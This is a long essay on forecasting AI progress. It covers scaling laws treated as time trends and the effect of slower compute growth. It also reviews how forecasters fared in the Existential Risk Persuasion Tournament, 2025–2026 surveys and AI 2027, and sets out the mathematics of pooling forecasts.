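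If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers will reach 300 times today's compute in about three and a half years. At that rate, a 14- to 146-fold disagreement in compute equals 1.6 to 3.1 years of progress. These numbers come from the extreme fits, and nobody has attached probabilities to them, so they aren't a confidence interval. Better curve-fitting programs would narrow the range, because the standard one's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Some disagreement would remain, though, since on simulated data two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold in their estimates of the compute required.

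### How a scaling law becomes a time trend

Suppose that compute grows exponentially, so that C = C₀·e^(gt). Substituting this into the scaling law gives

reducible loss = k·C^(−γ) = k·C₀^(−γ)·e^(−γgt)

where k is a constant. This is a time trend with a yearly rate of decline μ = γg. Sahal's result for experience curves used the same algebra, with cumulative production in place of compute and b in place of γ. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, data on loss and dates can't show whether the loss depends on compute or simply on time.

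| Compute exponent γ | Yearly fall in reducible loss, compute growing fivefold | Yearly fall, compute growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 4.5% |
| 0.178 | 25% | 15% |

The smaller exponent is at the bottom of the range of 0.05 to 0.15 that *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) collected from earlier studies. It is also the exponent for compute in the 2020 law, but that law has no E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss. The two exponents are therefore more consistent than they look. When 28% of a model's loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.178 on the reducible part has the same effect as one of 0.05 on the total.

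Forecasts that extend a time trend differ from those that use a scaling law once growth in training compute changes. If γ is 0.178 and that growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a forecaster who extends the old time trend would expect the reducible loss to be 24% of its starting value after five years, while one who uses the scaling law would expect 44%. Both would expect a much smaller change in the total loss. For a model like Chinchilla, the refitted formula puts only 8% of the loss in the reducible part, so cutting that part by a quarter lowers the total by 2%. More compute doesn't reduce the rest, which limits progress much as installation costs stop a wind farm from getting much cheaper.

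Although the algebra is exact, a scaling law is closer to an economy of scale than to an experience curve, because Wright's law uses cumulative production across all manufacturers, whereas C is the compute for a single training run.

The constants also apply to only one way of training models. Better algorithms lower the loss at a given level of compute, so the trend over time depends on effective compute, which grows 14-fold a year in the earlier estimate. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute would grow sevenfold, and the reducible loss would decline 26% more slowly. Without better algorithms, the same change would slow the decline by 43%. Past data may also be a poor guide to the constants. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times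 faster since early 2026.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Growth in compute may slow because larger investments take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent less than $30 million worth of compute almost immediately. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large new data center or power plant, which takes two to three years to build. For an investment of about $300 billion, the chip industry would first have to build a new cutting-edge factory, which takes four to five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the current growth rate is technically feasible until around 2030. These claims are compatible, because developers may not achieve all the growth that is technically feasible.

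The forecast from Whitfill and colleagues depends on what happens to algorithms when compute slows. They write the time horizon as a function of effective compute, so that

horizon growth = elasticity × (growth in training compute + growth from algorithms)

Growth here means growth in the logarithm, and the elasticity is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. A further assumption is that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. If all compute growth halves, both terms in the brackets halve, and so does growth in the time horizon. Better algorithms therefore no longer offset part of the slowdown, as they did in the calculation above.

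This assumption is the most open to dispute, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers would therefore have little effect in this model if hiring continued at that pace, though AI systems that did the work of many more researchers could have a large one.

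A slight bend in the data matters more. The Llama 3.1 models all used the same training data, so the largest had less data per parameter than the others. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the 2022 formula to calculate how much compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. Straight lines with a shared slope then explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each group, up from 91%, but the points still leveled off a little at the top. Fitting a curve that could bend increased the projected delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Thirty data points from two model families are too few to choose between those forecasts.

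A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, considers a more drastic case, in which a company suddenly loses 90% of its research compute and gets no more. In simulations with a model from the AI Futures Project, progress was about six times slower than if the company had kept its compute constant at the original level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its existing models and continues to find better algorithms. It would approach tenfold if better algorithms became very hard to find. The interval is wide mainly because the current rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. One important input came from a poll of AI researchers.

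### Researchers as well as computers

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to explain the progress of the whole field with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers, and A a measure of productivity. A and α have different meanings here than in the 2022 law. The value of α is based on American research and development companies, not fitted to the history of AI. Employees of these companies receive about 80% of the value that the companies add. Under standard assumptions about competitive markets, this makes the exponent on labor 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for computing.

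The result roughly matches the long-run record. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, which should double output, since 32^0.2 = 2. The number of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years. The match is impressive for an exponent taken from wage statistics, but it isn't a very demanding test, because almost any pair of steadily growing series will fit a formula like this for some exponent. Growth in the number of researchers should also have raised output further.

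The formula predicted AI capabilities less accurately. Benchmark-based measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is because AI's share of all computing has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but they had assumed a constant share and offered it after seeing the mismatch.

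Douglas and Verstyuk also compare their exponent of 0.2 with the exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 in scaling laws. They treat the similarity as further evidence for the model, but acknowledge that it isn't clear whether the exponents should be equal. The link between the fields is only an analogy here, because their exponent relates all the computing power in the economy to the output of thousands of researchers, while a scaling law's exponent relates the compute for one model to its error on one task. An exponent also depends on the measure of output. If a measure rises with compute as C^0.1, its square rises as C^0.2.

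In their model, the number of researchers has an exponent of 0.8, so doubling it raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises output by only 15%. Whitfill and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption about what limits research. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow has to choose between these views, and a scaling law fitted to finished models can't help because it doesn't include the number of researchers as a variable.

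### One curve for factories and neural networks

Novikov starts from a simple model of learning. A learner meets one situation after another and masters each kind the first time it comes up. If the kind numbered k comes up with probability p_k, the chance that the next situation is still unfamiliar after D trials is

x(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

If 1,000 kinds of situation are equally common, the share of new situations that are unfamiliar to the learner falls exponentially with practice. It is 37% after 1,000 trials and almost zero after 10,000. Real tasks usually have a few common situations and many rare ones. If the probability p_k of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−(1+s)), the unfamiliar share falls as D^(−s/(1+s)), where D is the number of trials. This is a power law, like Wright's law. With s = 0.5, ten times as much practice only reduces the unfamiliar share to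 46% of its previous value, because each further trial mostly repeats something the learner already knows.

Researchers studying industrial work and neural networks independently derived this same formula for the exponent. The model therefore connects the two fields mathematically and gives a reason why progress might follow a power law in both. Wright's law would describe a factory working through rare production problems, and a scaling law would describe a neural network learning rare facts and skills from its training text.

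It doesn't establish that either process works this way. Novikov shows that a mixture of fast and slow learners can produce the same curve, as can a training process that corrects some kinds of error faster than others. A forecaster therefore can't infer the mechanism from the curve. The model also treats every situation as either mastered or not, so practice on one never helps with another. Language models often handle questions they have never seen, and a theory that omits this ability leaves out much of what makes them useful.

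The similarity in numbers is no better as evidence, because the numbers measure different things. Doubling the data cuts the data term in the refitted law by 22%, which is a fall in prediction error. The 20% learning rate in the earlier example of an experience curve is close to that, but it is a fall in dollars per unit. The shared mathematics doesn't justify applying the error ranges from solar panels to language models. To justify that, someone would have to run the same kind of hindcast on many scaling laws.

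### From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters often predict a benchmark score in two stages. They first predict loss from compute, then fit a curve that relates loss to the score, usually an S-shaped one because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Errors in the predicted loss affect the predicted score most where the curve is steep.

The scoring method can also hide progress. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 75% to 90%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.6% to 5.6% to 35%. A developer whose small models get only 60% of steps right sees scores near zero and may conclude that the models can't do the task. Novikov cites evidence from one model that the apparent suddenness of a new ability largely disappeared when researchers switched to a continuous score. But other studies have found real changes,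 in which the exponent of a scaling law shifts beyond a certain size, and a forecaster who had only smaller models would miss them.

The evidence on how well such predictions work is mixed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* deals with near-zero scores by giving small models hints. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews other work and notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws when researchers control the training, which makes extrapolation from compute reliable. But some researchers first had to separate the predictable tasks from the others, and a method that works on selected tasks may not work on the one a forecaster cares about. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because training after pretraining can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. Training on material that resembles a benchmark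 can also make performance look more predictable.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses many existing models instead of training new ones. It reduces their scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying abilities. Within a model family, these abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others. The relationship between these abilities and performance on a harder task is similar across families, so researchers can fit it to all the models at once. The paper reports accurate predictions in three settings where ordinary scaling laws work poorly.

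This is useful for deciding whether a model that does well on cheap tests will also do well on an expensive one. It is less useful for forecasting a date, because the forecaster needs the standard scores of a model that doesn't exist yet and has to predict them from compute or a time trend.

### What loss misses

Pretraining loss has become a poorer guide to ability since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on this later stage. Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists losses and capability scores for four OpenAI models:

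| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with the losses of about 2 given earlier for general text.*

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A rough calculation supports this. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If scores rose at that rate as loss fell, the 0.002 drop in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points. This rate comes from only two models, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

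The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 but had nearly equal losses, so loss would have shown almost no progress.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 suggests that lower loss still helps. But a forecaster who ranked the four OpenAI models by pretraining loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, and it came third. To forecast a model like o3, a developer needs a second law for how ability grows during reinforcement learning. The 2022 formula doesn't cover this, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted its constants to models that had only gone through pretraining.

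## Judgment and trend lines tested on the same questions

Judgment and trend lines can be compared fairly only if both are used to forecast the same quantities. The closest thing to such a comparison that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### A tournament with 38 answers

Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the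 AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

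Both groups expected much slower progress, but their four mistakes were closely linked. Better language models drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all four wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities puts the chance of all four results at about one in 32,000, but that figure would be right only if the results were independent.

Forecasters had made this mistake before. In a 2021 contest described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. Participants in the tournament could revise their answers until the end of October, four months after Minerva, but their forecasts were still too low. In the 2021 contest's follow-up for 2023, experts underestimated progress even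 more than the forecasters did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Even so, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to roughly the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

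This is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a rare event a 3% chance and it doesn't occur. Her Brier score is an excellent 0.0009, but a rule that assigns 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The rule would get the worst possible score if the event occurred, but most rare events won't occur within three years. On the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much more than people expected, a no-change rule must have done very badly, so its good overall record must come from other questions. Trend extrapolation's overall record likewise can't show whether it would have beaten people on AI.

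The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture but more wrong about AI. The pattern looks more like a general habit of expecting slow change than special insight into either field. The habit probably helps on most questions, since most things change slowly.

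### Experts against models on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested the two approaches more directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used six energy technologies that had both real cost data and results from *expert elicitation*, a structured interview or survey in which specialists estimate a range of future values. They then calculated what four models, some using Wright's law and others the time trend, would have forecast from various past years. They judged the experts' and models' forecasts against real costs in 2019.

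CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research center with ties to the study, reports that the models' medians were closer than the experts' to the real cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the real cost much more often. A well-calibrated range of this kind misses one time in ten, but the experts' ranges were so narrow that they missed far more often. This overconfidence outweighed any advantage the experts had from knowing about new designs and planned factories before they affected the cost data.

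The comparison wasn't quite even, because the experts made their forecasts between 2007 and 2016, without knowing what would follow, whereas the researchers ran the models afterwards. The six technologies all came from one sector, so they are far from six independent tests, and none of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The comparison could include only technologies with cost records, but for a new technology experts are often the only source. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

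The median cost forecasts from both experts and models were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. The change was particularly sharp in wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over five years, two to four times its long-run value. Most experts hadn't anticipated this, and a forecast that extended the long-run trend would have missed it too.

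Energy forecasts can also be too optimistic. The tournament's participants expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. The 2021 comparison may understate such errors, because it would probably have left out a technology that had never taken off.

Experts may be better at judging a technology's features than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024) in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customization they need, and researchers match these ratings to the learning rates of technologies with similar features. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. These were easy tests because the histories of all three technologies are well known, but it is sensible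 to have experts describe the technology and to take the learning rate from past data.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Nobody has run a contest like the energy study for AI. The best short-range evidence comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast values for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 participants' median forecasts with the results:

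| Measure | Value given to participants | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
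| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

*The later values take account of OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.*

These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's. The benchmark forecasts were fairly close, and one was too high. But the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. Figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* indicate that about two thirds of participants answered after the o3 announcement, by which time the record score had jumped from 2% to 24%.

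Trend extrapolation would have helped with some questions and not with others. On Cybench, some participants ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the tasks sounded hard. Many did extrapolate revenue, expecting it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The $4.7 billion baseline was also out of date, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

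Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a typical group. However, those who expected it later were about as accurate on the survey's questions as those who expected it sooner. In the tournament, too, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. Accurate forecasts for next year are therefore poor evidence that a person's long-range views are right.

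### A scenario that ran ahead of events

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%.

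In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, the scenario's date. Its revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall pace depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the central trajectory in their model, but 0.66 times as fast as a curve they had published by mistake. Because these choices change the result so much, the forecasters' grade of their own predictions is only approximate, though they disclose the alternatives.

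Todd estimates that events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, but still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Revenue later grew well beyond what the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion at that time. Todd also finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

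### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The LEAP panel was too cautious about most of the fast-moving quantities in Todd's October 2026 scorecard:

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
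| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | not given | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast after joining the panel in August 2025, and he also expected a score of 97% in 2030. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40%, higher than he had forecast for a year later. The best score then came within three points of his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

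LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems, and the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. However, the hard set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the report. The earlier leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The jump in the best single score therefore overstates how much AI in general had improved. With so few problems, a forecast of 14% amounts to two correct answers, and a single new model can exceed it. Still, at least a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030.

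The time horizon forecast became outdated even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for December.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. A benchmark record can only rise, so by October a forecast for December can be proven too low but not too high. Todd's median for revenue across the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and he says he might have been too optimistic. He scores three of his forecasts as within his intervals and the other two as misses, both much too low. Early scoring can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath,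 but the proportion of low forecasts may fall once the year is over.

### Between an old trend and a new one

Todd's habit of placing forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one gives a reasonable central estimate, but the forecast goes wrong when the interval around it is too narrow to include both trends. Suppose a forecaster thinks that Epoch AI's two growth rates for the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6 and 14 points a year, are equally likely to hold. A forecast of 10 points a year minimizes her expected squared error, but it will be off by four points after one year and eight after two, whichever trend continues.

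Cotra's January 2026 forecast had this problem. The long-run trend gave about 18 hours for the end of 2026. The trend since 2024, with its doubling time of 109 days on METR's original tasks, gave about 64 hours. Her median of 24 hours was about a quarter of the way from the slow forecast to the fast one on a logarithmic scale. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so she saw less than a one-in-five chance of reaching the fast trend's 64 hours.

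She had placed third in the AI Digest survey, and Planned Obsolescence describes her forecasts for 2025 as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Having just overestimated benchmark progress, she had some reason to hesitate before extending the fastest recent trend.

She withdrew the forecast on March 5, less than two months after making it. Claude Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks persuaded her more than its uncertain 12-hour estimate did. Planned Obsolescence reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess is more than 100 hours, close to the 115 hours implied by the post-2024 doubling time of 89 days on METR's revised tasks.

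Changes in measurement make her forecast harder to grade, but they probably aren't large enough to make it correct. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the March curve-fitting correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. A 20% reduction equals about 1 to 2.25 months of progress, depending on whether horizons double every 3.6 months or every seven. The difference between 24 hours and 100 is much larger, at about two doublings.

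The LEAP panel's time horizon forecast was even closer to the slow trend. If a time horizon of 1.5 hours on April 20 doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly the experts' median. A doubling time of 131 days, METR's revised estimate for the period since 2023, gives 5.8 hours, and one of 89 days gives 11 hours. The match with the slow trend could be a coincidence, because panelists had many ways to reach their answers. But the typical expert's judgment evidently stayed close to that trend, even though evidence for a faster one had been public for months.

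At the start of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that large increases in reinforcement learning would produce a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

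Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. Much of the speed-up might have been a one-time gain from o3, so he expected doublings to take around 170 days over the next two years, almost exactly midway between the two figures. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at that rate gives about 12 hours for September 2026, or about 18 hours using METR's revised, higher estimate for GPT-5. On METR's newest tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about one working week. Changes to the tasks may explain part of the difference, but he seems to have corrected an overestimate and then underestimated progress.

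His reasoning was sound given the evidence he had. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish a lasting change in growth from a single good model, and a forecaster who switches to every apparent new trend will also often be wrong.

### Horizon, subject and direction

The length of a forecast matters most when growth is fast. If someone expects a quantity to double every seven months and it actually doubles every 3.6 months, their forecast will be too low by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 30 after three years. This may partly explain why the tournament's AI forecasts, which looked up to three years ahead, did so much worse than the one-year survey. But the two groups of forecasters were very different, and LEAP's forecasts went wrong within months, so the length of the forecasts can't be the only reason.

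The subject being forecast probably matters more. Simple rules do well when little changes, as in much of the tournament, and the energy models did well on technologies that already had a cost record. Extending past growth gave forecasts that were too low for AI revenue, and direct air capture had hardly any past growth to extend. None of the AI tests compared people with a trend rule fixed in advance for fast-moving AI questions alone. The comparisons with "the fast trend" all rely on knowing afterwards which trend continued.

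Most of the errors in the AI forecasts were underestimates, but a fixed upward correction would be hard to justify. It would have worsened the SWE-bench forecasts for 2025, AI 2027's predictions and Greenblatt's hopes for that August. The low forecasts also come largely from one period of rapid progress and often involve the same benchmarks, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

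The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

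## Pooling separate forecasts

These tests leave a forecaster unsure whether to rely on the panel, the slow trend or the fast one. Pooling avoids this choice by merging finished forecasts from several methods, usually by averaging them. Averaging people's forecasts works well. In the 2022 tournament, the group median was about one standard deviation better than a typical participant. Combining people's forecasts with those from formulas is less well tested.

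### Why an average can beat its parts

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was remarkably close to the real weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the research that followed and conclude that combining forecasts improves accuracy on average. Part of the reason is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

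squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are 8 and 14, so their average is 11. If the true value is 10, the two forecasts have squared errors of 4 and 16, which average 10, while the averaged forecast has a squared error of 1. If the true value is 20, the two squared errors average 90, and the averaged forecast has a squared error of 81. Averaging reduces the squared error by 9 in both cases because the gap between the forecasts is the same, but that is 90% of the error in the first case and 10% in the second. Averaging therefore removes the largest share of the error when the truth lies between the forecasts. Wang and colleagues note that errors rarely cancel out like this in practice, since forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping data.

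The effect of overlapping data can be calculated. Take three unbiased forecasts, each with an error variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is the sum of three variances and six covariances, divided by nine:

(3σ² + 6ρσ²)/9 = σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average | Reduction | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
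|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33σ² | 67% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67σ² | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.87σ² | 13% | 1.15 |
| 1 | σ² | none | 1 |

If the errors of three forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them shrinks the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 7%. Adding more forecasts of the same kind would hardly help. The average of n forecasts has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where σ² is the error variance of each forecast and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. This never drops below ρσ², so even with a thousand forecasts the variance would be only 20% lower than with one.

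Nobody has measured ρ for expert panels, trend lines and scaling laws, because the three have rarely been applied to the same question. It is probably high, because panelists look at METR's chart before they answer, and the people who extend the chart or fit scaling laws use results from many of the same models.

A bias that all three methods share is worse still. If every forecast is off by b on average, so is their mean, and its expected squared error is

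b² + σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3

When the forecasts' shared bias b is as large as σ, the standard deviation of each forecast's remaining error, averaging three forecasts reduces the expected squared error by a third, compared with two thirds if there were no shared bias. If the remaining errors also have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is less than 7%. Shared bias is a realistic worry because most AI forecasts since 2021 have been too low. If expert judgment, experience curves and scaling laws all fail to predict a speed-up, their average will too, and their agreement will make the forecast look more trustworthy than it is.

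### Choosing the weights

Equal weights seem wasteful if one method is more accurate than another. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets 1 − w. Suppose σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight and the combined variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it gets all the weight, and the other forecast is worthless. At 0.8, it gets 133% and the other gets −33%. This looks absurd but has a logic to it. The two forecasts usually err in the same direction and the worse one errs further, so the gap between them indicates which way the better one is wrong.

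But a forecaster has to estimate ρ, and the weights are very sensitive to it. Someone who used the weights for a correlation of 0.8 when the real correlation was zero would get a variance of 2.2, more than twice that of the better forecast alone. Bates and Granger already suspected that estimates of the correlations would often be too poor to use. They suggested ignoring correlations and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error. In the large comparisons that Wang and colleagues review, this did better than trying to account for correlations.

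Even this simpler rule often fails to beat equal weights, which researchers call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Estimation error explains much of it. If two methods are equally accurate and have independent errors, equal weights are ideal. A forecaster who doesn't know this and sets the weights from ten past errors of each method will give the first method a weight between 21% and 79% in 95% of cases, and the combined variance will be 9% higher on average than with equal weights. Using equal weights when one method's variance is really twice the other's causes a similar loss of accuracy, with a variance 12.5% above the ideal. Estimating weights therefore helps only when the methods differ a lot in accuracy or have long records. For AI, nobody has ten resolved questions that a panel, a trend line and a scaling law all forecast. Past accuracy can also mislead, because the method that did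 best under an old trend may do worst under a new one.

The largest tests of simple averages come from the M competitions, in which researchers forecast many data series with statistical methods. In the first, published in 1982 and covering 1,001 series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall. A method that learned its weights from a large collection of other series came second, so estimated weights can do well when there is plenty of data to learn from. Wang and colleagues also describe more elaborate schemes that combine forecasts with neural networks, but the supporting studies tested fewer than ten series, and the researchers may have picked those series because the method worked on them.

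### Pooling whole distributions

A forecast of AI progress should be a distribution, and there are two common ways to merge distributions. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)

A *logarithmic pool* multiplies them, raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total is one:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

For a yes-or-no question, these are the mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds.

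Linear and logarithmic pools differ most when the forecasts disagree. If two forecasts are normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and centers a distance d apart, both pools with equal weights are centered halfway between them. The linear pool has a variance of s² + d²/4, so disagreement makes it wider, and if d is large enough it has two peaks. The logarithmic pool has a variance of s² however far apart the forecasts are. It also gives zero probability to any outcome that even one forecaster has ruled out.

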